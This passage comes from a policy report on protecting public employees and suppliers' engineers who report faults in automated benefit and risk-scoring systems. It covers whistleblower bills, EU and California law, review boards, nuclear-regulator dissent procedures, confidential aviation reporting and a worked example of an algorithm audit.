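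Under S. 1792, an employee whose company punished her for reporting would first complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the procedure in a whistleblower law for aviation workers. The burden of proof would be divided as it is for federal employees under the 1989 Act, but the bill has no extra condition for staff whose job is to find faults.

This division of the burden of proof would matter in disputes like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. Under the bill, if her objection qualified as a report and contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation to a high standard.

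An employee would probably have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, because the aviation law sets that limit and the bill sets no other deadline for the complaint. The six-year limit that the Legal 500 gives for the bill is for going to court. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court, with a jury.

If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. An engineer on $120,000 who was out of work for a year could claim $240,000 in back pay. If the company had sidelined her on full salary, she would have no lost pay to double. She would depend on compensation for other harm and on any other remedy the department or court thought appropriate, which could include an order to restore her duties.

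No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not make her go through arbitration or mediation first. A confidentiality clause would therefore be no defence for a company that punished her for telling a regulator. The clause could still bind her when she spoke to a customer or a journalist, since the bill gives her no right to do that. The bill protects only a "lawful act" and provides no separate immunity for collecting evidence. An engineer who copied claimants' files to prove the fault could face the same problem as Richard Boyle in Australia. The bill does not require anyone to investigate or correct the model.

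### The bill's progress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the Judiciary Committee's chair in support of the bill.

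In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in a 50–46 vote unrelated to AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

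In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but the request failed. Senators from both parties blocked a range of other bills that way in their last week before the election recess, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). On 5 November, The Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending. The request could have failed even with 99 senators in favour of the bill, but its supporters still need committee action, floor time or another bill to attach it to before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

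### The contractors' bill

The city analyst would be better protected under a less publicised bill, the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), which does not mention AI. The version a committee approved in December 2025 would strengthen existing protection for people who work for federal contractors and grant recipients. The Senate passed the bill in April 2026, but it can't become law unless the House also passes it before this Congress ends.

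They can report much the same kinds of wrongdoing as federal employees, but it has to involve a federal contract, grant or funds unless it is a danger to public health or safety. The bill lists state governments and their political subdivisions, including cities, among the grant recipients. If the analyst's office runs a benefit with federal money, and she reasonably believes that the biased score breaks the rules attached to it, she would probably qualify. A violation involving only city money would not count. Neither she nor the engineer would have to establish whether the system was AI.

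The bill would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to the contract or grant. For example, an engineer could refuse to release a model unlawfully, and an analyst could refuse to use an unlawful score to stop someone's benefits. This protection extends beyond reporting, but employees who rely on it take a risk, because they may find out only afterwards whether the order was unlawful.

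The bill's stated purpose is to deal with federal officials who order reprisals. An agency embarrassed by a supplier's engineer can ask the supplier to remove her from the project, and a supplier that wants its contract renewed has good reason to agree. Current law forbids reprisals made at an official's request, except for some binding directives within the official's authority. The bill would deny all officials the authority to request a reprisal and would let investigators propose discipline for any who did. Like S. 1792, it would forbid waivers.

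### The European route

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive (Directive 2019/1937) covers both public and private employers. It protects civil servants, contractors and suppliers' staff. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the directive's listed fields. Those fields include data protection, so an analyst in a European city could already report that a risk score used nationality unlawfully, as the Dutch benefits model did. The list does not include discrimination law as such, though member states may add to it.

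Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, extends the directive to breaches of that Act. Under the Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to decide eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The Act places duties on the companies that build these systems and the offices that use them. A scoring system that only selects people for fraud checks may also count as high-risk, but its supplier could dispute that.

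Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to benefit systems. Until then, an analyst whose only complaint is that a high-risk system has poor data or weak oversight may have no breach of the Act to report. She would be wise to base her report on data protection law, which the delay does not affect.

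The directive has three features that the American bills lack or provide only in part. First, an organisation that receives an internal report must acknowledge it within seven days and say within three months what it has done or plans to do. A similar rule would have entitled Colleen Taylor to hear how Robodebt's managers were following up her report, but not to a correction. Second, if an employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify its action on other grounds. Third, an agency may, but need not, open its internal reporting channel to its suppliers' staff, which would let an engineer warn the office that uses her model.

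A person who reasonably thinks she must disclose confidential information to reveal a breach is also not liable for disclosing it. She is not liable for how she obtained it, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. The protection for disclosing information would have helped Boyle more than the protection for obtaining it.

In November 2025 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool that lets people anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. The tool suits engineers at companies that build these models. National authorities are usually the right place to report problems with a city's risk score, and the quality of their response will vary with their staff and budgets.

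### Whom California's SB 53 leaves out

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Sayidali and colleagues note that it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's transparency rules. Both protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

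That excludes nearly everyone in the cases described so far. Neither the city analyst nor an engineer at an ordinary supplier of risk scores works for a frontier developer. The British Home Office uses an OpenAI model to summarise asylum interviews, but an OpenAI engineer who found that the summaries left out accounts of torture would not have found a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The harm from a benefit system is usually spread over thousands of people, each with a separate wrong decision, but SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident.

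California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would protect the analyst better. It covers public employees who report a suspected violation of federal, state or local law to a manager or a government agency, whether or not reporting is part of their job. Sayidali and colleagues describe state laws as patchy. They say that most protect only reports of legal violations, and that New York is an exception.

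Congress may also replace some of the state rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a federal proposal would take over the area covered by the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that one of its authors hoped for a hearing in November. Under the proposal, companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. This change would affect frontier developers' staff much more than analysts in welfare offices.

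### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

All these laws deal mainly with reprisal after a report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) instead proposes an office for the AI industry that would receive and investigate reports, pay for useful ones and protect the people who made them. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and 13 of them concerned government bodies.

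At least 17 of the 30 (57%) suffered retaliation. The evidence was unclear in three more cases, and counting them gives the upper figure of 67%. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal. The small sample adds further uncertainty. If 17 is the right count, the 95% confidence interval for the retaliation rate among people on such lists is about 39% to 73%.

The retaliation rate is far above the 22% in the Australian staff survey, but the choice of cases could explain most of the gap. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases, and they largely discount its low rate of anonymity (13%) for that reason. They do not similarly discount the retaliation rate when they use it to argue for protection. Their sample also contains only successful reports, so it can't show what makes a report succeed.

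The study is more useful on how people behave. Half of the 30 people first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged reporting in at least 40% of cases. Both findings suggest that an outside office might get better and earlier reports if it could show that it followed them up.

Beri and Baker's ten recommendations include:

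- rewards set as a large percentage of the penalty, with penalties high enough to deter violations
- a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people facing threats of violence
- anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform, with strong security for people's identities
- enough staff and money to process reports
- publicity and training, public endorsements, and an advice service for people unsure whether they have grounds to report

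The advice service would be especially useful to a supplier's engineer, who could ask what her confidentiality agreement allows before she says anything to her employer. It is also the easiest of the main proposals to try, because it needs no new penalties.

### Objections to rewards and a separate office

One objection to rewards is that they invite false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if the office rejects them. Their main model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme, which received about 24,980 reports in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Many of those awards probably arose from reports made in earlier years, but the figures still show that the SEC rejects or sets aside most reports. A false report can still harm an innocent employee or company during the investigation, even if no penalty follows.

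Another objection is that rewards may displace the moral motives that most of the 30 seemed to have. Beri and Baker found conflicting experimental evidence on this but concluded that rewards are worthwhile overall. They suggest that people with other incentives to report, such as auditors, might not need the same payments. They also warn that generous rewards could make AI companies resist audits.

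Rewards based on penalties are poorly suited to public systems. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalty, but a welfare office that uses a biased score usually pays no penalty, so the city analyst would usually get nothing for coming forward. If the government did fine the office, the money would come from the budget that pays for benefits. Rewards make more sense for the supplier's engineer. If her company knowingly lied about the model's accuracy to get paid with federal money, she might be able to sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. On a recovery of $2 million, a share of 15% to 25% would be worth $300,000 to $500,000. She would get no reward for reporting an honest mistake in the model, even if it harmed many people.

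A separate AI office would also need rules to enforce. Beri and Baker designed theirs to uncover breaches of AI regulation, but the United States has few federal rules of that kind. Europe has more, but a separate office there might duplicate the work of data protection and market authorities. Staffing is also a problem. Critics say the SEC's programme has only 30 to 50 people to sort its reports, which works out at roughly 500 to 830 reports per person a year. An underfunded AI office could leave warnings unanswered, which would confirm the fear that keeps people from reporting.

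If such an office could only handle reports about AI, it would also have had to turn away warnings about Robodebt, which used no AI, and CAF-11, where Dutch officials did the work by hand. A specialist office could still be worth having, because a labour inspector or an ombudsman may not know how to test a model, but its engineers would help more people if other investigators could borrow them. Their employer would also need a legal right to the supplier's records, because a supplier's engineer may be protected when describing a fault but not free to hand over the code that proves it.

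## Review boards and formal procedures for dissent

A review board examines a system before or during use and either advises on it or has the power to stop it. The board can sometimes get a supplier's code without relying on an engineer to hand it over.

Whether a review board can help an analyst who has a warning depends on who may bring a case, whether staff can do so without going through their manager, what data the board sees, whether its advice is binding, and whether that advice is published. A board that took cases only from managers could not have taken one from Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned about Robodebt.

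The table compares four examples. In Canada, experts review federal systems one at a time, while the largest American agencies have standing AI boards. West Midlands Police in England has had a data ethics committee since 2019, and Washington State set up a temporary workgroup in 2021.

| | Canadian peer review | US governance boards | West Midlands committee | Washington workgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
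| Who brings a case | The department that wants the system | Agency officials | The police force | Members chose from three systems named by the legislature |
| Can staff go without their manager? | No procedure for it | No procedure for it | No dedicated procedure | Anyone could attend the meetings |
| What it sees | Documents, and the model where possible | What officials supply | Proposals and test results | Written answers, but not the algorithm |
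| Is its advice binding? | No | Depends on the senior official in the chair | No | No |
| What the public can read | The review or a summary | Waivers, but not necessarily the board's discussions | Minutes and papers | Minutes, papers and recordings |

### Canada's peer review

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any tool that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. The department that wants the system fills in a questionnaire, which determines the system's impact level from 1 to 4. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a score above 25% puts a system in level 2 or higher. At least one expert must then review it. A level 4 system needs review by at least two experts and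 the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The department whose system is under review chooses the reviewers, may pay them and assembles their evidence. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Its long list of suggested documents includes source code, performance figures, tests for bias, the instructions given to staff and a summary of feedback from stakeholders, but has no separate entry for warnings from the staff who will use the system. Reviewers can talk to the project team, so a data scientist on the team can raise doubts with them, but a caseworker in a regional office would need an invitation to do so.

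A department can reject the reviewers' recommendations if it gives reasons. Reviewers have more leverage over the questionnaire. If they find wrong answers, they should not continue until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. Stopping work can delay the system, because the department has to publish the review or a summary before launch. This leverage is fairly new; *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) listed peer review among the directive's problems when departments did not yet have to publish reviews and had no set time for doing them.

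*Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, a summary published by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, describes the review of a tool that sorted work-permit applications and automatically approved the eligibility part of routine ones. The tool used fixed rules and no AI, and officers made the final decision on every application. Data scientists from the foreign ministry studied documents that the immigration department had supplied, and had no significant concerns about launching the tool.

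They did find two gaps that affect staff. The department had not clearly stated who would audit the tool and respond to concerns about it, or how it would keep officers from trusting the tool too much. In reply, the department clarified who was responsible for monitoring and arranged for staff to reassess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week. Such a sample can reveal errors that no officer has noticed or wanted to report. But the department did not explain in its published reply where an officer should send a concern about a particular result.

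The department also left the sorting rules out of the officers' manual to reduce the risk of automation bias. An officer who doesn't know the rules may judge the rest of the file more independently, but she can't notice that a programmer misread the regulations when writing a rule. The department could give the rules to the people who check the random sample and withhold them from the officers who decide cases.

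Since these reviewers supported the launch, the case can't show what a department does when reviewers object. It is also hard to tell how many systems get this scrutiny. Canadian agencies had published 22 impact assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), and the federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because many of the listed systems make no decisions about clients and some are still in development.

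Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry in Canada's register of federal AI uses and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Entries rarely specified how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures, and some described error-prone tasks such as classification without mentioning any uncertainty. The study covered only the entries, so staff may have had training that nobody recorded. Outsiders still can't tell from the register whether staff have objected to a system. The government planned to consult the public on the register's design in 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), and a field for known faults would be easy to add.

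### American boards and waivers

Memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, April 2025), requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including an independent review before officials accept the risk. If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

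The largest agencies, those subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act, also had to convene an AI governance board within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. An official at the level of deputy secretary, usually an agency's second in command, chairs the board (OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*). A chair this senior can get the board's decisions carried out, which an outside committee often cannot do, but may also have approved the budget of the system in question.

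Each agency's Chief AI Officer has a similar conflict. The officer promotes AI across the agency but also oversees compliance with the safeguards and sets up the process for independent review. The officer can also waive one or more of the safeguards, although the agency must publish the waiver, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet that describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". A data scientist with bad test results would reasonably prefer to take them to someone else, even if the officer is conscientious about risk.

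Agency heads can also give the job to the existing chief information officer. According to Charles Borges, the chief information officer who had to accept the risk of DOGE's cloud project was himself part of DOGE. Publishing waivers helps only if the officer recognises that a safeguard applies and admits to waiving it.

The memo does not cover every harmful system. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for certain consequential decisions, so an agency might argue that a score used only to select files for checking does not qualify. A fixed averaging rule like Robodebt's would probably not count as AI. The Federation of American Scientists describes the memo as more flexible and more agency-driven than the Biden administration guidance it replaced. An agency could use that flexibility to give staff a direct route to the board, but the memo does not require one. There is no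 well-documented case of a federal board stopping a system because an employee warned it.

### What happened when boards objected

The West Midlands committee has had more public disagreements. It advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner, whose office publishes the committee's papers. Members can recommend that a project go ahead, change or stop, but the chief constable decides.

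In 2020 the committee considered Most Serious Violence, a machine-learning model meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. It was part of a national project funded by the Home Office and led by the West Midlands force. In August, WIRED reported that the project team had found a coding error in its definition of the training data. The team had claimed accuracy of up to 75%, but the corrected model did much worse. Committee members unanimously refused to support the team's proposal for further development. The police had never used the model in operations.

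The model's developers had reported its fault to outsiders, and the papers were public, which is rare. But the committee did not discover the error, and the corrected results already gave the police a good reason to abandon the model. The case would be stronger evidence of the committee's influence if the police had wanted to deploy a model that appeared to work.

In Washington State, a board objected to a system that was already running. The Washington State Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021) describes how officials, researchers and advocacy groups held ten public meetings on a budget of $12,000. The board examined Washington ONE, which predicts reoffending and affects the supervision and prison programmes of about 27,000 people at a time. Members sent the prison department questions that the American Civil Liberties Union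 had drafted, then followed up on the answers.

The vendor treated the algorithm as a trade secret, and even the prison department had only limited access to it. Members therefore could not establish for themselves how the system worked or how much of it was machine-learned. Their one measure of its accuracy was an "area under the curve" of 0.72. This means that, given one randomly chosen person who reoffended and one who did not, the system would give the reoffender the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The group concluded that this value reflected considerable inaccuracy and that nobody had adequately tested the system for bias.

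State law required the department to use a risk assessment system, so the group could not consider ending its use. The group recommended regular monitoring for bias, with independent testing where a vendor keeps the algorithm secret, but the department did not have to follow these recommendations. Prison department staff belonged to the group as the department's representatives, and a junior officer who disagreed with the department's answers would have had to say so in a recorded public meeting.

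### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies more on the people who use a system than on boards. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, called deployers, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

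Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the market authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a caseworker and a data scientist show their manager that a benefit score singles out people with two surnames because of a name-matching fault. The manager may still dispute how serious the risk is, but can no longer treat the warning as only a suggestion for the next version. However, the duty to suspend falls on the office, so the caseworker can't suspend the system herself.

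Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Article 27 requires the assessment to cover:

- how, how long and how often the office will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer
- how people will oversee it
- what the office will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints

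The office then notifies the market authority of the results. It does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 does not require it to consult its own caseworkers. An office could therefore complete the form correctly without learning that some banks drop the second surname. Landau and colleagues would address this more directly by involving operators and decision makers in design and testing, and by having agencies run pilots on real cases before launch. They also propose that nobody whose case is in the pilot should end up worse off than under the old system. They offer no trial showing that these proposals catch more errors.

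None of the three articles yet applies to benefit systems. On 29 June 2026, the Council of the European Union adopted the amendments that postponed them (Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for benefit systems, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, instead of August 2027. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

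The amendments may affect training sooner. According to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position*, organisations would only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure it. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems once it applies.

### Does authority to override protect the person who uses it?

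An official can have the authority to reject an output and still risk discipline for doing so, as former naviHealth employees said they did. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly forbid a deployer from counting an official's overrides and rating her lower for them. The deployer may have good reasons to count them, since research has found that some overrides are useful corrections and others show bias.

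The official could argue that a manager who punishes every override has not given her real authority, and so has broken Article 26. The argument is sensible but untested. Her position would also depend on whether she reported anything. Changing the result in one case is a decision and may not count as a report. If she also told her manager or a regulator that the office was punishing overrides, she would have reported a suspected breach of the AI Act and could rely on Article 87 once the duty applied.

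An agency could close most of this gap with a short rule that nobody may use an official's number of overrides against her without first checking whether the overrides were correct. A second person would check by reading a sample of the files without seeing the score. The rule would protect officials with good judgment and still let managers deal with those who override carelessly or unfairly.

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, published a report on flawed assumptions about human oversight, such as the belief that an override button is enough (described in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Australia's aged-care software, for example, kept its override button after the government took away assessors' power to use it freely.

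### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two procedures for formally recording an employee's disagreement. It has used versions of them for decades, and its Management Directives 10.158 and 10.159 set out the rules.

The non-concurrence process applies while a document is still in draft. An employee who disagrees with the draft can decline to concur and explain why in writing. Managers must respond in writing, and the disagreement and the response stay with the document's record.

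An employee files a differing professional opinion to challenge a position that the agency has adopted. She normally talks to her supervisor first, but she doesn't need the supervisor's agreement to file. She sends a written statement to a programme manager outside her own chain of command, who checks that it qualifies. A senior manager then appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision, and she can suggest one of its members. The panel and the employee agree on what the issues are, and the panel then examines them and reports. The senior manager makes a decision, and she can appeal it to the agency's top staff official. If she wants the file made public, the agency can release it after removing sensitive information.

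Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, took a case through the whole procedure. In 2013 he argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed, and that the plant should not run until its owner had shown it was safe. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the agency rejected his appeal and then published the file.

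Peck lost, but he got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision. Taylor never got one from Robodebt's managers. Outsiders could also read and judge both sides of Peck's case. The procedure offered less assurance of independence, because the panel and the appeal official all worked for the agency whose position he was challenging.

NRC employees file only a handful of differing professional opinions in a typical year, though the agency has thousands of staff. Most disagreements may end in ordinary discussion, or people may be afraid to file. The agency's staff surveys and a 2018 internal study of reprisal give some support to the second explanation. Some employees who had used the procedures believed their careers had suffered, and others said fear of this kept them silent. These are employees' own judgments, with the same weaknesses as other surveys of reprisal.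 In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers went outside these procedures and petitioned it as private citizens over a fault in the power supply to reactors.

Non-concurrence would have been especially useful in the two best-documented cases. If Social Services staff could have attached a refusal to the Robodebt proposal, ministers would have seen that the legal objection still stood. A formal dissent by Sandra Palmen in the Dutch benefits branch would have had an author, a date and a place in the archive, which her memo lacked.

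The procedure would need some adjustment for automated systems. A panel that examines a disputed output months later must be able to reproduce it, but the agency may have updated the model by then. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep every version, with its settings and training data, so that the same inputs give the same result when someone challenges a decision. They want to help the public contest decisions, but the same records would help staff. There is no known trial of an NRC-style procedure designed for public automated decision systems. The procedure's long use in nuclear regulation shows that an agency can run one, but it doesn't show that such a procedure would catch faulty models.

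### Confidential reports in aviation

A caseworker who notices something odd in two files may not want to start a formal dispute with her agency. Aviation has a simpler way for staff to report such concerns. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

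The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which does not regulate or employ the pilots, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Experienced analysts read it and may phone the sender for details. They then remove the identifying information and return the part of the form with the sender's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, though it can't order anyone to do so. Other reports go into a public database.

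People who file reports also get limited protection from the regulator. The FAA normally won't fine them or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. The system has received more than two million reports, and gets about 100,000 in a busy year. The Home Office inbox for faulty asylum summaries received seven reports in four months. The comparison is rough, since aviation has far more people and many more kinds of error, but the protection gives pilots an incentive to report errors, and asylum caseworkers have no such incentive.

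| | Differing professional opinion | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| What people report | A decision they think is wrong | A hazard, incident or mistake |
| Who knows the author | Managers and the panel | NASA's analysts, until they remove the name |
| What the author gets | A written decision and an appeal | Proof of filing and limited protection from penalties |
| Volume | A handful a year | Up to about 100,000 a year |
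| Use for public automated decisions | No known trial | No known trial |

Confidential reporting has worked outside aviation. NASA has run similar systems for American railways and for the Department of Veterans Affairs' hospitals, so a government agency can let outsiders collect its employees' reports. The AI field has so far adopted only part of this approach. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects failures so that developers can learn from one another, but it relies mainly on news stories and other public accounts. In their open letter of June 2024, staff of AI companies asked companies that build advanced AI to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to their boards, regulators and an independent organisation. The proposal did not cover government bodies such as welfare offices.

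In a version for caseworkers, the promise would have to come from their own agency. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, which agreed to limit its penalties, but caseworkers mainly fear their managers. The agency would have to promise not to try to identify a caseworker who filed a report, and not to discipline her for an honest mistake she reported, such as accepting a wrong output. The body that ran the reporting system would also need temporary access to the claimant's file to check her account, and would have to remove the file number, which could identify her, from anything it sent back.

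The main benefit would come from pooling reports. At the benefit agency in the earlier example, caseworkers clear about 100 people with two surnames every month. If only one in ten of those cases led to a report, an analyst would have ten similar reports after a month and 30 after three. The analyst could not use them to work out how often the score was wrong, because people choose what to report, and NASA's database has the same limitation. But after reading 30 accounts of a missing surname, a data scientist would know what to look for in the full table.

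## Outside auditors, ombudsmen and their right to see the records

A data scientist who received thirty matching reports of a missing surname would know what to look for, but her managers could still reject what she found. An audit right is the legal power of a body outside the operating unit to obtain a system's records, data and documents and to test the system. If such a body takes up her warning and establishes the fault from the agency's own files, the case no longer rests on her word, and managers have to respond to the evidence instead of questioning her judgment or motives.

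An auditor can also demand files that an employee may not copy, so the employee only has to say where they are. This would have spared Richard Boyle some of his difficulty in Australia. If the auditor asks for a year's records from the whole agency, managers may never learn who suggested looking.

| Body | Who starts an inquiry | What it can obtain | What it can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
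| National audit office | Usually the office itself, though anyone can suggest a subject | Government records | Report to parliament |
| Ombudsman | A member of the public, or the ombudsman | Agency records and answers | Recommend a remedy and publish |
| US inspector general | The inspector, often after a complaint from staff | All the agency's records, and outside documents by subpoena | Recommend changes and refer crimes to prosecutors |

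These bodies usually can't order an agency to change a system, so their influence depends on what they publish and who reads it.

### An algorithm audit step by step

Suppose the data scientist at the benefit agency has reported that the score flags 100 of the 400 claimants with two surnames but only 400 of the other 9,600. Her manager replies that people with two surnames may commit more fraud. An auditor takes up the case.

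The auditor first obtains the model as it stood in the month under review, its training data, the instructions to staff, and logs of the model's inputs and score for each person. She then reruns a few hundred logged cases. If her scores differ from the logged ones, the agency has given her the wrong version or incomplete data. She needs the old logs because records change, as they did in Allegheny County. She should also ask staff where to look, because the Dutch auditors who searched by file name missed Sandra Palmen's memo.

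Next she measures errors for each group. Her team can't settle the dispute from the flagged files alone, because the manager's explanation is about fraud among all claimants. Without seeing the scores, they check all 500 flagged files, the 300 unflagged files of people with two surnames, and a random 1,000 of the other 9,200 unflagged files. They find 30 frauds in the random sample, which suggests about 276 among the 9,200.

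| | Two surnames | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud among flagged claimants | 5 of 100 | 200 of 400 |
| Fraud among unflagged claimants | 15 of 300 | About 276 of 9,200 |
| Overall fraud rate | 5% | About 5% |
| Innocent claimants | 380 | About 9,124 |
| Innocent claimants flagged | 95 | 200 |
| Share of innocent claimants flagged | 25% | 2.2% |

Fraud is equally common in both groups, so the manager's explanation fails. An innocent person with two surnames was about 11 times as likely as anyone else to be checked. The 2.2% would stay the same even if the estimate of 276 were a third too high or too low.

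To find the cause, the auditor reruns the model with the missing surnames filled in, as the supplier's engineer could have done.

She then asks which statute lets the agency use the data, whether the agency carried out the assessments the law requires, and whether the effect on one group is unlawful discrimination. Using software can be unlawful even when it works as its designers intended. Robodebt's program divided annual incomes correctly, but the law did not let officials treat the result as proof of a debt.

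Auditors normally show the agency a draft before they publish. This catches mistakes, but it also lets managers bargain over the wording, so the auditor should keep a record of the changes they request. A year later, the auditor repeats the test on new cases, because an agency may describe a recommendation as implemented once it has written a policy. Only a new measurement will show whether the 25% figure has come down.

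### The Dutch audits

Dutch national auditors found that they could analyse the algorithms in several government systems, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). They were testing a claim managers sometimes make, that an algorithm is too opaque for outsiders to audit. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors wrote one in consultation with government organisations. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The auditors link each audit question to a risk and judge that risk by the technique, the origin and quality of the data, and the effect on citizens, according to the EUROSAI IT Working Group's *Algemene Rekenkamer NCA*.

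In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms used by nine organisations against a list of basic requirements, and six failed (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The nine ranged from a tool that sends traffic fines to the right address to one that partly automates decisions on housing benefit. The auditors chose them through a risk analysis (Netherlands Court of Audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022), so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

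An organisation can also fail a basic requirement without making wrong decisions, for example by never testing for bias. This helps staff who suspect that a score is biased but cannot prove it. They can ask whether anyone has checked, and an auditor can establish that nobody has.

The auditors also warned that withdrawing an algorithm is not always safe. When the Social Insurance Bank, a benefits agency, stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

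A survey two years later suggested that much of the government's AI was outside this kind of scrutiny. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, 167 of them still experimental. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% (about 22) appeared in the public register. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The figures depend on what the organisations chose to report, so an analyst who knows of an unlisted system may have useful information for an auditor.

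In February 2026 the Dutch probation service faced criticism for using algorithms full of errors to judge whether prisoners were likely to reoffend, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

### Audits in Britain and Australia

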